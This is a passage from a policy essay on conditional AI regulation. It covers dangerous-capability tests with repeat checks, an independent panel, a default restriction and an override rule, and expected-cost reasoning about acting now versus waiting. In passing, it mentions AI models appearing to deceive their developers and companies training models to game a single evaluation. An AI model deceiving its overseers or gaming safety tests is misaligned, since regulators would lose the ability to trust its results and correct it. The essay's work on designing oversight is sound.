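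If a second test of the same quality made errors unrelated to those of the first, about 4 dangerous models and 1 harmless one would fail both, so about 81 percent of the models that failed both would be dangerous. A rule could therefore require only a mild, reversible step after the first failed test, such as a short delay for another test, and keep the more burdensome safeguard for models that fail twice. However, requiring two failures would miss nearly twice as many dangerous models as relying on one test.

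Rules can also last longer than the reasons for them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* gives the example of 15 disaster scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, that the US government chose in the mid-2000s. These scenarios kept shaping the government's list of emergency capabilities long after the main threats had changed. Companies may also learn to pass a particular test without making their models safer. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey strongly agreed (1.47) that thresholds should be "future-proof", which the researchers took to mean frequently updated. But every update is a chance to weaken the rule. The same independent panel that judges the models could revise the test, with the old test applying until the new one is ready.

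### One clause, rewritten

A vague clause such as "If a model shows dangerous cyber capabilities, the minister will take appropriate measures" leaves the minister to decide what counts as dangerous, who will check for it, when to respond and what to do. Each row of the table settles one of these points. The numbers are only examples.

| Step | New wording |
|---|---|
| Name the test | The developer must submit a new model to the testing institute 45 days before release. The model fails if, without human help and with its safeguards off, it breaks into a defended test network in at least three of ten attempts. A second team repeats any failed test. |
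| Name the judge | If the model fails both tests, an independent panel of five decides whether it has crossed the threshold. By four votes, the panel can also reach this finding on other evidence. |
| Set the deadline | The institute finishes testing within 30 days, and the panel decides within 14 more. If it reaches no decision, the model counts as having crossed the threshold. |
| Set the default | The developer may then offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, until the panel finds its safeguards adequate. |
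| Price the override | The minister may suspend this restriction once, for 30 days, by publishing signed reasons next to the panel's finding. A longer suspension needs a vote in parliament. |
| Keep it current | The panel reviews the test every six months. The old test applies until a new one replaces it. |

The default is milder than a ban because politicians have tended to cancel the most drastic automatic measures. It may be too mild for the most dangerous models, which would need a second threshold with a stronger safeguard. The panel's power to use other evidence makes it harder for a company to escape restrictions by training a model to fail at one network, but it makes the outcome less predictable for honest developers. Testing delays every developer by up to six weeks, even if its model turns out to be harmless.

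The minister no longer has to believe the evidence or want to act. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the tests catch a dangerous model, a 0.8 chance that the panel agrees, a 0.7 chance that the minister lets the restriction stand, and a 0.8 chance that the institute and developer can carry it out. With each chance conditional on the steps before it, the product is about 0.40, compared with 0.19 in the first example. Both sets of figures are invented, and parliament could still repeal the clause.

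### Measures that don't wait for a test

Some critics would rather not make safeguards conditional. One of their arguments is that cautious people in 2020 might have committed, for example, to pausing if an AI model seemed to deceive its developers. Models have since done things like this, and developers have carried on. If each generation of officials gets used to the last warning and moves the threshold, a conditional policy may never lead to action. A safeguard that applies today requires no forecast of how officials will respond to future evidence, although they still have to want it now and keep it in place later.

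The main cost is the one that led Karnofsky to propose conditional safeguards, which is that developers of harmless models have to pay too. Whether that cost is worth paying depends partly on the response forecast. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and fully prevents a harm of 100, and there is a 30 percent chance that a dangerous model will appear. Adopting the safeguard now costs 10. If officials wait, and q is the chance that they will impose it in time, the expected cost is:

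0.3 × [10q + 100(1 − q)] = 30 − 27q

The conditional policy has the lower expected cost only if q is above 20/27, or about 74 percent. At 90 percent its expected cost is 5.7, which makes it clearly better. At 19 percent, as in the first example, its expected cost is nearly 25. An official who overestimates her own resolve will therefore choose conditional policies too often.

If the safeguard cost 25 instead, waiting would be better even with q as low as about 22 percent. Cheap measures such as incident reporting, inspections and a named lead agency are therefore good candidates for adoption now, while it makes more sense to wait before restricting useful models. Build time also matters. Strong protection for model weights may take years, so a company that starts on it only after a test result could be too late, even if its managers respond exactly as they said they would.
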